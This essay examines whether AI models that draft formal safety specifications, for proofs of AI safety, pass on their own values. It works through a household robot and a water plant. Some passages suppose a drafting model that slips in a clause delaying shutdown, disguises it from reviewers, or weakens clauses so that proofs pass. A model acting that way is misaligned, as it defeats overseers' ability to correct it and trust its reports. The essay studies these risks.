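# Whether AI-drafted safety specifications inherit the drafting model's values

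## What a safety guarantee rests on and what the drafting model is asked to do

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, comparable to those regulators demand of aircraft and nuclear power plants. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named and defined the family. Under these proposals, a developer goes beyond testing and proves that the system obeys a safety specification, or bounds the probability that it does. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours or effects of the system are acceptable.

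To write that statement, people start from a requirement in ordinary language, such as "the robot must not hurt anyone in the house", which only a small number of experts can translate into mathematics. Proponents hope that AI models will do much of the translating, and ARIA, a British government research funder, has built a programme around the wider idea. A drafting model is an AI model that turns a requirement into a formal specification. A short requirement can't cover every situation, so the drafting model also has to settle cases that nobody mentioned. The proposals therefore face the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend.

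### What a proof depends on

The case for proofs starts from the fact that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper compares this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% a decade.

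A guarantee of this kind has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification says which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that proves the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. For a household robot, one of the applications in the paper, the world model would contain room layouts, the robot's motors, and the ways people in the house might move. Because people are hard to predict, the world model can include a set of actions a person might take, and the proof must hold for all of them. The specification might say that the arm never presses on a person with more than a certain force. The verifier would check that the robot's controller stays within that limit in every situation the world model contains.

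In the formal version in the paper's appendix, a policy π is the rule by which the system picks actions, given everything it has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. A specification ψ takes π and m and returns a number between 0 and 1. A verifier V<sub>ψ</sub> computes or estimates ψ(π, m). A guaranteed safe AI system is the tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V<sub>ψ</sub>⟩, provided that V<sub>ψ</sub>(π, m) is in a permissible set.

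No symbol in that tuple represents the intent, meaning the set of behaviours that the people behind a requirement would accept on reflection, including in cases they did not mention. The paper's informal definition does ask that the specification encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, but whoever writes ψ must meet this requirement, and the verifier cannot enforce it. A proof establishes that the system satisfies the specification in the given world model, not that the specification was the right one.

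Errors in the world model are easier to account for. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps still holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. For an error probability of one in ten thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 90%. The definition also permits a distribution over several specifications, which helps if one of them is right but does little if they all omit the same thing.

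Sometimes the gap between specification and intent is small. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and one of the paper's authors, describes a toy case in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. He and a colleague trained a neural network to add binary numbers, used an automated tool to extract the algorithm as Python code, and then proved in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, that the code adds any two numbers correctly. Nobody disagrees about what addition means, so the proof left little to worry about.

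Safety is rarely as easy to specify as addition. In *MAGS* (Wu, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), AI models translated programs into Dafny, repaired them and proved them safe. All 100 terminal scripts (short programs that issue commands to an operating system) had valid proofs, but only 82 passed independent security tests. The 18 failures clustered around privileged access and concurrency, where the formal description of the software libraries left out effects that matter for security. The security tests also cover a finite list of cases, so the number of secure scripts may well be lower than 82.

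Their robot experiment went wrong in the opposite direction. All 20 verified robot-arm policies avoided collisions, but none did its task as well as the original, because the repair models often dropped any movement whose effects were hard to prove safe. Adding rough definitions of success as an extra constraint raised the number that kept their function to 11 of 20.

Engineers have long distinguished verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification meets the needs of users and society. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, also separates them and calls validation against downstream effects on society "fundamentally challenging". It adds that current methods cannot give strong assurances about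 the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. For now, guarantees are limited to programs and narrow machines.

### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining a specification by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The household robot can serve as the example throughout.

- Level 0: there is no specification. The maker trains the robot on recordings of housework and ships it.
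- Level 1: a pool of human judges goes by intuition and preference. Twenty people watch the robot at work and say whether it looks safe.
- Level 2: the specification is in natural language, and a black-box AI system (one whose inner workings nobody can read) interprets it. Before each action, a language model gets the sentence "do not hurt anyone" and a description of the plan, and answers yes or no.
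- Level 3: people write formal specifications by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize. An engineer writes that the arm stays below 25 centimetres a second whenever a person is within a metre.
- Level 4: the top level is logic, but neural networks stand in for certain human concepts. The rule says that the arm stops whenever someone is in distress, and a network decides from camera images who is in distress.
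- Level 5: an AI system synthesizes the parts of the specification, and people audit all of them. A model writes eighty clauses about hot pans, stairs, medicines and pets, and a safety team reads all eighty.
- Level 6: people write comprehensive specifications by hand, at great effort. A group of experts spends years on a definition of harm that covers anything the robot could do to anyone.
- Level 7: the specification encodes everything that humans might want, in all contexts. The robot could work in any home on earth without another word of instruction.

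The ranking assumes that each level succeeds, but success is much harder at some levels than others. Engineers already routinely write Level 3 specifications for drones and medical devices, and the paper suggests login systems that provably refuse anyone without the right credentials and AI chips that provably run only in certain places. Level 6 is much harder to specify. In the paper's sketch of a definition, an event causes harm, roughly, if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. Somebody has to supply the default for every context, and the paper presents the definition only as a starting point.

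A model's interpretation of human concepts enters the specification at levels 2, 4 and 5, in a different way at each level.

At Level 2, the model interprets the requirement anew each time the system acts. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which set out how the companies' models should behave, are similar to such a requirement. As Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, developers train the values in such documents into the models. Suppose the robot plans to take the car keys away from a man who has been drinking. Whether this "hurts" him depends on what the word came to cover during the model's training. Nobody can look up the answer in advance, because no drafted specification exists.

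Level 4 produces a formula that people can inspect, but the meaning of "distress" in that formula depends on the model's interpretation. The proof covers whatever the network labels as distress. If the training images mostly showed people crying and shouting, the network does not label a child who goes stiff and silent as distressed, so the arm keeps moving and the theorem remains true. More data may not fix this. On the related problem of learning reward functions (numerical scores of how good an outcome is) from human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues note that most data sources fail to single out one function even with infinite data.

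At Level 5 the model interprets the requirement once and writes down its interpretation. This improves on Level 2 because, before the robot enters a house, people can debate a clause that limits contact force to 50 newtons. But the audit, as the paper describes it, covers only the individual clauses. If the model writes eighty clauses and omits one about locking a door with someone behind it, the safety team's checks won't cover the omission.

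Wu and colleagues' procedure comes near Level 5. People wrote a small logical core and the top-level safety properties for each domain. Models then drafted formal descriptions of library functions from the official documentation, and another model critiqued the drafts. The descriptions for each library had to accept three safe test programs and reject three unsafe ones. The researchers then froze the descriptions so that no model could weaken a rule to make a later proof succeed. People audited a random 20% of what the models drafted. Level 5 requires people to audit all of it, because a partial audit could miss the kind of omission that caused 18 of the terminal scripts to fail.

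### Why anyone wants a model to draft

Cost is the main obstacle to verifying software by hand. The standard example is seL4, a verified microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). Wu and colleagues cite about 200,000 lines of proof for its 8,700 lines of C code, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code, and about 20 person-years of work. Few people can write such proofs. Their own system, which uses models to write the proofs, took 36 to 68 minutes and cost $8.60 to $10.17 for an average program, depending on the domain. Those figures exclude the one-time work of building the formal descriptions for each domain.

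Finding proofs can safely be left to an AI system because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark says in *Provably Safe AI* that a proof checker fits into 350 lines of Python. The AI system can be unreadable or even untrustworthy, because the checker will reject a bad proof. In Tegmark's proposal, the human writes the specification and the AI system builds both the tool and the proof.

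Specifications are also long, and those at Levels 5 to 7 get longer with each concept they cover, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose AI help there too. Models could suggest new specifications, criticize proposed ones, and generate cases where two candidates differ. In one of the paper's examples, a model would go further and infer the intended function of old, buggy software from its code in order to replace it. No 350-line checker exists for any of this, because no file contains the intent that a checker would compare the draft with. Whether the alignment problem simply moves into the draft at this point is a separate argument.

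The three kinds of help expose people to the model's judgement to different degrees. A suggestion puts the model's reading straight into the text. A criticism steers people's attention, so they may overlook whatever the critic overlooks. A distinguishing case, which is a concrete scenario that one candidate specification accepts and another rejects, leaves the decision with people. For example, candidate A might forbid the robot ever to press on a person with more than 50 newtons, while candidate B allows more force to stop a fall. A model can then describe a woman who trips at the top of the stairs, with the robot close enough to grab her arm. Anyone can say what should happen without reading formal logic. However, this method only finds cases where A and B disagree, so it misses anything both get wrong.

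### Skills and values in unfamiliar cases

How much to trust a drafting model depends on how it handles cases unlike those in its training, where its skills and its values may or may not carry over. Capability generalization is how a model's skills carry over. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds can drive a hire car in Lisbon, because steering, braking and reading the road work there too. Value generalization is how a model extends the values it was trained on. Whether the same driver still stops for pedestrians in a city where nobody else does depends on the driver's values, which a driving test doesn't measure. Researchers can study the two separately. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts trained agents into new mazes with unfamiliar goals, where they have to use their skill at finding a way through, and infers what they value from their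 behaviour.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) gives an example closer to drafting. A health assistant notices that a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family doctors. The assistant could conclude that the patient wants explanations or wants family doctors, and the record fits both equally well until a specialist who explains treatments becomes available. The benchmark contains thousands of such choices, in which a value and a superficial feature always occurred together in the examples and were separated in the test. Across nine models from 2025 or earlier, predictions followed the value in 30% of cases on average, where guessing would give 50%. Instructing the models to go by the value helped somewhat but still left them below chance. Because the examples were in the prompt, this is evidence about how models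 guess at someone else's preferences rather than about values they absorbed in training, but such guessing is a fair description of the drafting job.

Training a model on one value can also change others in unexpected ways. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that training models to be more empathetic made them likelier to promote conspiracy theories. They trained models on single values and measured the effect on 66. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would shift the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). Measurements of the models' internal activity predicted this better, at 0.45, but still left most of the pattern unexplained. Trained values can also fail to spread. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training one model on "aligned" documents changed its behaviour in situations close to the training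 material, but on more realistic chat and agent tests it scored about the same as after training on misaligned documents.

Nate Soares made the strongest claim about the two kinds of generalization in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicted that AI systems will at some point start to work well in domains far beyond their training, but that their alignment will not carry over. He asserts this more than he argues for it, and other writers reject it. Even without such a shift, a drafting model can write flawless temporal logic (a formal language for what must hold over time) and still take "hurt" to mean something its users would not accept.

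Having an AI draft the safety specification may remove the alignment problem, or it may move the problem into the draft, where the model has to guess what people meant in cases they never mentioned.

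## The argument that drafting moves the alignment problem

Someone who thinks that the problem only moves into the draft can argue for this in four steps.

1. Requirements are vague. "The robot must not hurt anyone in the house" leaves most situations undecided.
2. Writing the requirement as a formal specification settles those situations anyway, including the ones nobody mentioned.
3. When a model writes the specification, the model's own way of extending human concepts to new cases decides how they come out.
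4. The proof carries the result into the finished system, and no step of the proof compares it with what people meant.

If all four premises are true, a flaw in how the drafting model generalizes values ends up in a machine that is certified as safe, but some of the premises are stronger than others.

### How well the premises hold up

Apart from cases like addition, almost any requirement worth proving is vague, and adding a catch-all clause doesn't fix that. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an imaginary time machine called the Outcome Pump, which makes futures that score well on its user's wish more likely. Every wish automatically gives a huge negative score to futures in which the user presses the machine's Emergency Regret Button, which stands for "and nothing else that I would hate". The user starts to reach for the button, but a burning beam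 falls and kills him. Because he never pressed it, this future scores very well.

Some vagueness is also useful. A family may agree that their robot must not hurt anyone and still disagree about whether it may physically stop a grandfather with dementia from walking out into the snow. The vague rule lets them agree, but it doesn't contain an answer about the grandfather for a drafter to find.

The premise that formalizing settles every case is nearly true by definition. The specification ψ returns a number for every policy, including one that locks people in rooms. If no clause mentions locked doors, that policy scores as well as one that leaves the doors open. Some harms can't be written into a clause at all. A world model that contains only positions, speeds and forces has no variable for humiliation, so nobody can write a rule against humiliation in its terms. A drafter can reduce the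 problem by adding a rule that the robot stops and asks whenever a case is unclear, though somebody still has to define "unclear". The rule works for laundry but not when a woman is falling down the stairs, because stopping is then itself a decision.

The premise that the model's own generalization decides these cases is easier to weaken, because people can reverse a decision if they see it. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, explains an early and very ambitious plan by David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, who also proofread their account. In that plan, language models called elicitors help people express their wishes in the formal language of the world model. Some elicitors also look for extreme situations in which every stated wish is satisfied but people are still unhappy, which shows that a wish is missing.

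There may not be that many visible decisions to review. Suppose the eighty clauses for the household robot contain three debatable choices each. A safety team that spent five minutes on each choice would finish in twenty hours. Omissions are harder to find. Human drafters leave gaps too, but a mistake by one company's engineer mostly stays in that company's robots. If many companies use the same drafting model, the same gap could appear in all of their robots.

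The people who fund this research accept that the proof carries the draft forward unchecked. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of the ARIA programme, that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A trust base is whatever people have to take on trust because no other part of the system checks it. Ammann's response is to fund tools that help people write and audit specifications, for instance by pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions. The thesis also proposes monitors that check, while a system runs, whether its observations fit the world model, which is the mathematical model of its environment. Such a monitor can catch an error in the world model, but it would probably miss an error in the specification. If a robot locks a door with someone behind it, exactly as the world model predicted, the monitor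 won't flag a problem because the observations fit the model.

The danger is greater than the fourth premise suggests when developers train the system on the specification. In the plan that Kolly and Segerie describe, an agent learns by trial and error inside the world model, and its reward comes from the same wishes that the proof later checks. Such training favors policies that score well, and a policy that exploits a gap in the specification may score better than one that doesn't, as with the falling beam. If a robot instead learned from recordings of housework and the developer only checked it against the specification afterwards, the same gap might do no harm for years.

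### Where Dalrymple puts the moral questions

Dalrymple accepted much of this argument in 2023. That August he published a list of core AI safety problems, with a proposed solution to each. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) still sorts research agendas by the problems on that list. It lists 24 agendas that address the first problem, that value is fragile and hard to specify, and six that address the second, that AI systems tend to resist correction.

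He proposed solving the first problem by specifying the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, instead of trying to specify value. He granted that even the absence of a catastrophe is hard to specify, but he thought that most of the difficulty lies in connecting human concepts to physical mechanisms, and that AI systems at about human level could do much of that work.

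A commenter replied with a catastrophe that seems to involve all of human values, in which AI systems wage a war of ideas that leaves everybody effectively insane. A specification that forbids this has to separate honest arguments from manipulative ones. The commenter didn't see how anyone could do that without specifying human values or solving metaphilosophy, the question of what makes philosophical reasoning correct. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI and philosophy, similarly says that defending people against AI-powered persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy. He lists such persuasion among several risks and thinks at least one of them will likely stay unacceptably high without a long pause in AI development.

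Dalrymple answered that the most powerful AI system in his proposal is never allowed to make a moral argument. It may only submit a plan with a proof that the plan meets the specification, and such a proof contains no claims about what ought to happen. All the moral arguments take place before or during the drafting of the specification, and he said people should do the drafting with AI assistants that are no smarter than humans.

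According to this answer, the moral questions remain and an AI model helps to answer them in the draft, but they are less dangerous there than they would be in the hands of a superintelligence. One of Dalrymple's two reasons is that the assistants are weaker, although weaker models may also draft worse. A weaker assistant isn't necessarily harmless, since many swindlers are no smarter than their victims.

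The other reason is that the draft has much less to cover. Kolly and Segerie call this the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, the claim that a set of fairly coarse constraints can keep a system from doing anything terrible without a full account of human values. In Dalrymple's example, people don't need to understand music to know that their ears are safe as long as the sound stays below 80 decibels.

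The example works because scientists know what damages hearing and can measure it, but they have no such scale for manipulation. Suppose an assistant talks with a lonely man every evening, and after a year he has stopped seeing his friends, although everything it said was true and kind. Nobody could say which quantity should have stayed below which limit. For such cases, Dalrymple proposed penalizing a plan for moving the world away from the course it would take if no powerful AI acted, and treating human behaviour as so uncertain that the safest plan is to leave people alone. The commenter asked how he would define that distance. Everything an AI system does has indirect effects on people, so the definition must allow most of them and still exclude propaganda. Whoever writes it has to decide which influences on a person are acceptable, which is the moral question the coarse constraints were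 meant to avoid.

Another commenter imagined a future in which tiny machines have taken the world apart, recorded everything and started an enormous calculation on the recordings. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on the moral worth of what happens in the calculation. A specification may rule out good futures if it bans all of this kind, or let in terrible ones if it permits them. A constraint that only has to hold for a few years can postpone this question, and Dalrymple wanted his plan mainly to buy time.

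Even coarse constraints contain moral choices. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple wanted to express most wishes as boundaries that an AI system must not cross, such as the one around a person's body. This would protect people from violence and pandemics, but it would probably also stop the system from preventing deaths from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary. Dalrymple was optimistic about finding constraints that keep people safe for a few weeks, while Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. A reader of their post asked whether household robots could do chores under the plan at all.

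No experiment has settled whether coarse constraints are enough. In a later review of the post, a co-author wrote that his main concern was the complete lack of prototypes after two years. Dalrymple himself gave the whole plan about a 30% chance of working in time. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on using such checks as a gatekeeper for powerful AI has become less likely, and ARIA's programme now concentrates on more modest uses such as secure software, energy grids and clinical trial design. These uses raise far fewer moral questions for the drafter than the survival of humanity does, though a clinical trial still raises some.

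### Three things a draft could inherit

The worry that a draft "inherits the model's values" can refer to three different faults, which need different remedies.

A draft can reflect the model's misunderstanding of people. Suppose the model defines "hurt" as physical injury and wrongly believes that parents would accept a robot that screams at their toddler. If someone asked the model directly, it would give the same wrong answer. More information would help, whether from better training or a conversation with the parents.

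A draft can also contain the model's own judgement on a matter that people left open, such as whether to take the car keys from a man who has been drinking. Some families would hide the keys, and others would call that theft. A model can predict both reactions correctly and still write a clause that favours the man's freedom. More information about people wouldn't settle which family is right. Ammann's thesis treats this as a question of legitimacy, because specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and competing preferences. The programme calls for affected people to deliberate over these choices, and defines success as specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Someone must also decide who counts as affected. Kolly and Segerie ask whether the parties would be countries, religions, companies or generations, and how much weight each would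 get.

Finally, a draft can serve the model's own aims. Suppose training has left the model with a strong preference for finishing tasks. It has learned that people want to be able to switch a robot off at any moment, but it writes a clause that delays shutdown until the current job is done. Teaching the model more about people would not fix this and could make it worse, because a model that can predict reviewers' concerns can also make the clause look harmless. People or systems that don't share the model's aim need to check the draft.

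The text of a clause may not reveal which of the three faults it contains. "The robot may enter bedrooms at night without knocking" could come from any of them, and the proof would work the same way. Asking the model, separately from the drafting, what the people in the house would say about the clause helps. A model that misunderstands them will predict that they'd be happy with it. A model that has made its own judgement will say that families differ. A model with its own aim may admit that people would object, or it may lie.

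### Understanding human values without sharing them

The main reply to the argument is that a drafting model must understand human values but need not share them. A lawyer can write a faithful will for a client whose wishes she finds foolish.

The reply comes out of an older dispute about whether AI systems would understand people. Stories such as the Outcome Pump led many readers to expect that common sense would be very hard to teach to a machine. When language models turned out to have a good deal of it, critics said the people who had raised the alarm should worry less. Some of those people answered that they had always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, and had doubted only that it would care about them. The critics replied that current models also carry out instructions as people intend them, which is more than predicting what people want. This dispute matters most for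 systems that act in the world. A drafting model only produces text, so it can do much more of its job just by knowing what people want.

A little set notation makes clear how much further. Let I be the set of behaviours that people would accept on reflection, B the set that the model believes they would accept, and D the set that the draft accepts. The symbol △ stands for the behaviours that belong to one set but not the other. Then

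D △ I ⊆ (D △ B) ∪ (B △ I).

In words, whenever the draft is wrong about a behaviour, either the model misjudged what people would accept or the draft departs from what the model believes. Better understanding shrinks only B △ I. The reply therefore holds if the model also reports its understanding honestly, so that D △ B is small. (Where people left a matter open, I is not a single definite set, and understanding alone cannot complete the draft.)

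A model can draft a specification that departs from its own understanding without any secret plan. It may write what reviewers like if its training rewarded that, or weaken a clause it knows people care about if its training rewarded specifications that were easy to prove. Wu and colleagues froze their library descriptions to prevent this.

The reply reduces the alignment problem without removing it. The drafting model doesn't need to care about the people affected, but it does need to be honest about what they want, and training has to instil that honesty. This is a much smaller demand, and people can partly test it. They can describe a thousand situations to the model in ordinary language, ask what the people affected would accept, and compare its answers with what the draft accepts. A mismatch shows that the draft departs from the model's stated beliefs. The test fails if the model lies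 in the same way both times, or if none of the situations involves the gap in the draft.

Honesty is also hard for people to judge from outside. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that learns to value transparency, meaning clear explanations of its reasoning. Later it becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't describe what happens inside it. Human raters cannot reliably tell these from accurate explanations, so more training on their ratings doesn't help. A drafting model that explains each clause to a safety team could have the same fault.

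Models may also misunderstand people's values, and those that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested guessed them worse than chance. Newer models may do better, but the reply holds only if they do well in cases that no benchmark contains.

### Whether skills or values carry over further

Soares predicts that an AI system's skills will carry over to new domains but its alignment will not, which bears directly on drafting. One reason to believe this is that mistakes about facts cause failures that expose them. An engineer or AI system with a wrong theory of bridges would see bridges fall down. Caring about the wrong things isn't corrected in the same way, because a bridge that leads to the wrong place can still stand.

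The opposite view is that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Judging an outcome is often easier than bringing it about; a diner can recognize a bad soup without being able to cook a good one. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of text in which people praise, blame and forgive each other. They may therefore pick up human standards early and apply them to situations that nobody has described, as a reader can recognize cruelty in an unfamiliar setting. On this view, a system far from its training would start making clumsy mistakes before it became malicious.

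If Soares is right, drafts could look better while getting worse. The model's reading of "hurt" would match other people's less as cases became stranger, but the logic would be flawless, so auditors would have no warning. That would be a reason to use drafting models only for familiar cases. If the opposite view is right, the model would know what people want and care about getting it right, but might express this badly in logic. Distinguishing cases would catch many such errors.

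However, understanding human values is a skill, so Soares's prediction implies that it will carry over along with the model's other skills. The two sides can therefore agree that a capable model will know what people want in unfamiliar cases, which keeps B △ I small. They disagree about whether the model will still honestly report what people want. This makes the disagreement over drafting narrower than the one over AI systems that act on their own, which concerns all of a system's values.

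Neither side has strong evidence. Experiments on value generalization are mostly recent and mostly about behaviour in chats, games and agent tasks. OpenAI found that training on "aligned" documents changed a model's behaviour mainly in situations similar to those documents, which fits Soares's side somewhat better. But OpenAI tested one model and didn't train it to report what other people want.

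### Whether any specification could be faithful

So far the argument has assumed that a faithful specification exists and that the question is whether a model will write it. Spizzirri denies that one can exist for human values as a whole, as part of a case against every method that aligns an AI system by optimizing it toward a formal representation of them. The case combines three philosophical problems. Facts about what people choose don't logically imply what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and mercy have no common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, so no single function can rank all outcomes correctly. And any fixed description of values will stop fitting the world as AI systems change it.

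Spizzirri thinks each problem blocks solutions to the others. Learning values from data requires the data to converge on a stable answer, but people's values conflict. Giving each value a weight could settle the conflicts, but data cannot provide grounds for the weights. Even good weights go out of date when the meanings of the concepts change.

How much of this applies to guaranteed safe AI depends on how ambitious the specification is. The argument applies fully to a specification of everything humans might want in all contexts. It applies much less to a speed limit for a robot arm, because people who rank liberty and mercy differently can all agree that the arm must not crush fingers. Spizzirri also claims less than the title suggests, and presents the argument as a limit on what such methods can achieve, not as a reason to think they are useless.

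The gap between facts and obligations matters less when a model drafts a specification than when it learns values from behaviour. A drafting model doesn't have to deduce what ought to happen, because it can offer a guess for people to accept or reject. Their decision supplies the obligation that the data could not. Spizzirri objects that asking people about every decision doesn't scale, but with a specification people decide once for each clause, and that decision covers every action to which the clause applies.

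Conflicts between values are harder to avoid. Several stakeholders can each write a specification, but the system can follow only one policy at a time. Spizzirri points out that choosing this policy again requires the comparison between values that Berlin thought impossible. Dalrymple's plan makes the choice by bargaining, limited to outcomes that leave nobody worse off than in a world without superintelligence. One objection is that two fanatics from different sects are enough to rule out every such outcome. If each sees any improvement in the life of someone outside his sect as a loss, then nothing can improve for anyone without making one of the fanatics worse off in his own view. Real negotiators would presumably overrule them, but then someone has to decide whom to overrule.

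The problem of changing concepts may be the most serious one for drafting, because a specification that people approve once is a fixed description. In one of Spizzirri's examples, about consent, an AI assistant must get people's approval before it does anything important, and over time they come to trust it so much that they approve things they would once have refused. In the household, a clause might let the robot enter a bedroom only after the person inside says yes. After a year the person says yes without listening. The robot still satisfies the clause, the proof is still valid, and the drafter made no mistake that anyone could have pointed out at the time.

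Dalrymple's plan limits this damage by giving every system an expiry date, after which people can revise the specification. Spizzirri replies that updating turns "a static trap into a moving trap". This seems too pessimistic, since a clause one year out of date usually does less harm than one twenty years out of date. But revision depends on people noticing that a word has changed meaning, and the reviewer may be the same person who now says yes without listening.

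## The choices a drafter makes in turning a vague requirement into formal terms

A requirement about tap water leaves a drafter many decisions. Suppose a town puts an AI system in charge of its water plant, where it sets the chlorine dose, opens and closes the valves and picks the disinfectant. The town council gives a drafting model one requirement, "never supply water that harms people". Too little chlorine lets germs through, and too much is a health risk. This case is still easier than most, because instruments can measure chlorine and US regulators have already set limits for it.

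### What the sentence leaves open

The drafting model has to answer at least seven questions before it can write a formula.

- Who counts as "people"? Most residents only drink the water and wash in it. In kidney dialysis, chemicals in the water can pass into the blood. The Virginia Department of Health says that water treated with chloramine (a compound of chlorine and ammonia) is safe to drink if it meets the federal standard, but that some dialysis patients develop anemia if nobody filters it.
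- What counts as harm? Infection certainly does. But chlorine, which prevents infection, also forms by-products such as chloroform that may damage health. A plant that adds more of it reduces one harm and increases another.
- Where is the threshold? J. J. Keller's *Maximum residual disinfectant levels* (2024), a reprint of the federal rule, gives 4.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L) for chlorine and for chloramines, and 0.8 for chlorine dioxide.
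- Over what period? Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2007), the official collection of US federal rules, plants compare their average over a year with the 4.0 limit. J. J. Keller's *Compliance requirements* reprints the same rule. The lower limit works differently. According to eCFR's *Disinfection* (2026), part of the government's online copy of the rules, disinfectant in water entering the pipes may not stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours.
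- Which exceptions? The council wrote "never". Federal rules require plants that don't filter their water to inactivate 99.9% of a common parasite every day, "except any one day each month".
- Compared with what? Slightly polluted water is worse than bottled water and much better than no water in a heatwave.
- Which instrument stands for each word? "Chlorine" can mean free chlorine or the total including chloramines, at the plant or at a kitchen tap. Pennsylvania DEP's *State Disinfectant Residual Requirements* (2015), a comparison by the state's environment agency, lists 0.04 mg/L as Delaware's definition of "detectable", while the federal rule uses the word without defining it.

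Under the federal rule, a bacteria count can stand in for a chlorine reading, because water with no measurable disinfectant still counts as having some if it contains at most 500 bacteria per millilitre. eCFR's *Analytical and monitoring requirements* (2026) also restricts compliance tests to approved methods, so readings from the fast sensor that the AI system watches may not count legally. To define a symbol for "people are ill", the drafter may need a neural network that reads clinic records, and the network's training would then determine which complaints count as illness.

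If each question had three plausible answers, there would be 2,187 possible drafts, and the council did not choose among them when it approved the sentence.

### Three drafts

In temporal logic, □ means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and ◆ means "at some earlier moment". Let c be the concentration of chlorine, including chloramines, in the water at the plant's outlet, in mg/L.

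Draft A keeps chlorine between two limits at every moment:

□ (0.2 ≤ c ≤ 4.0)

Draft B limits the yearly average. The box cannot calculate averages, so the world model has to supply one as an extra quantity m, the average of c over the past 365 days:

□ (m ≤ 4.0)

Draft C adds two clauses to Draft A. Dialysis patients must get a warning before any change of disinfectant, and the plant may never cut the supply:

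□ (0.2 ≤ c ≤ 4.0) ∧ □ (change → ◆ warned) ∧ □ open

Here "change" is true at the moment the plant switches disinfectant, "warned" is true when the warning goes out, and "open" is true while water flows to the town.

The warning clause has an easily missed fault because ◆ sets no limit on how long ago the warning was given. One warning in 2026 would satisfy the clause for every later switch until the plant closes. A better version, ◆<sub>[14,60]</sub>, means "at some moment between 14 and 60 days ago". The 14 has a precedent in the Texas Administrative Code's *Sample Language for Notification Upon Changing from Free Chlorine to Chloramines*, which requires written notice at least 14 days ahead and names dialysis clinics among those who should get it. The 60 is a guess that any drafter might make, and nobody in the town would know it was a guess. Draft C uses this window from here on.

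A reviewer will find both 0.2 and 4.0 in the federal rules, but the drafts apply them differently. Draft A is stricter than the rules because it applies both limits at every moment, while regulators apply the upper limit to a yearly average and allow up to four hours below the lower one. Draft B applies the upper limit as the regulators do, but has no lower limit.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a dialysis clinic must filter its water through two carbon tanks in a row, or a similar pair of components. It must test the second one if water from the first contains more than 0.5 mg/L of free chlorine, more than 0.1 mg/L of chloramines, or at least 0.1 mg/L of total chlorine. CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal rules, listed the same limits in February 2026.

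The plant must normally keep at least 0.2 mg/L in the water it sends out, so no dose can satisfy both sets of numbers. EPA's *Common Health Questions Related to Monochloramine* (2009) resolves the conflict by having chlorine removed before the water reaches the dialysis machine. The patients' safety then depends on the clinic's filters, and the plant's remaining duty is to warn. Draft C adopts this division of responsibility, although the council's sentence doesn't mention or imply it.

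### Running a year of operation through them

The drafts can be compared on trajectories, which are records of what the plant does over time. In the first row below, the yearly average is (10 × 5.0 + 355 × 1.0) / 365, or about 1.11, so Draft B accepts a trajectory that Draft A rejects.

| What the plant does | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 mg/L for 10 days, 1.0 for the other 355 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
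| 0.15 mg/L for three hours, otherwise 1.0 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| No chlorine all year | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Closes the valve for two days for no reason, with 1.0 in the pipe | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Switches to chloramines overnight without a warning, at 2.0 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Raises the dose from 1.0 to 3.9 overnight without a warning | accepts | accepts | accepts |
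| Keeps supplying water at 1.0 after a solvent spill in the river | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Closes the valve after the spill until the river is clean | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Whether people would accept ten days at 5.0 depends on the reason. If a water main broke and sewage got in, they would probably want the extra chlorine, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) permits "to a level and for a time necessary to protect public health". If a pump stuck open, they would want the system to detect the fault and stop. If the chlorine readings are identical in both cases, no formula about c alone can distinguish them. The drafter needs a variable for the broken main, and the world model may not have one.

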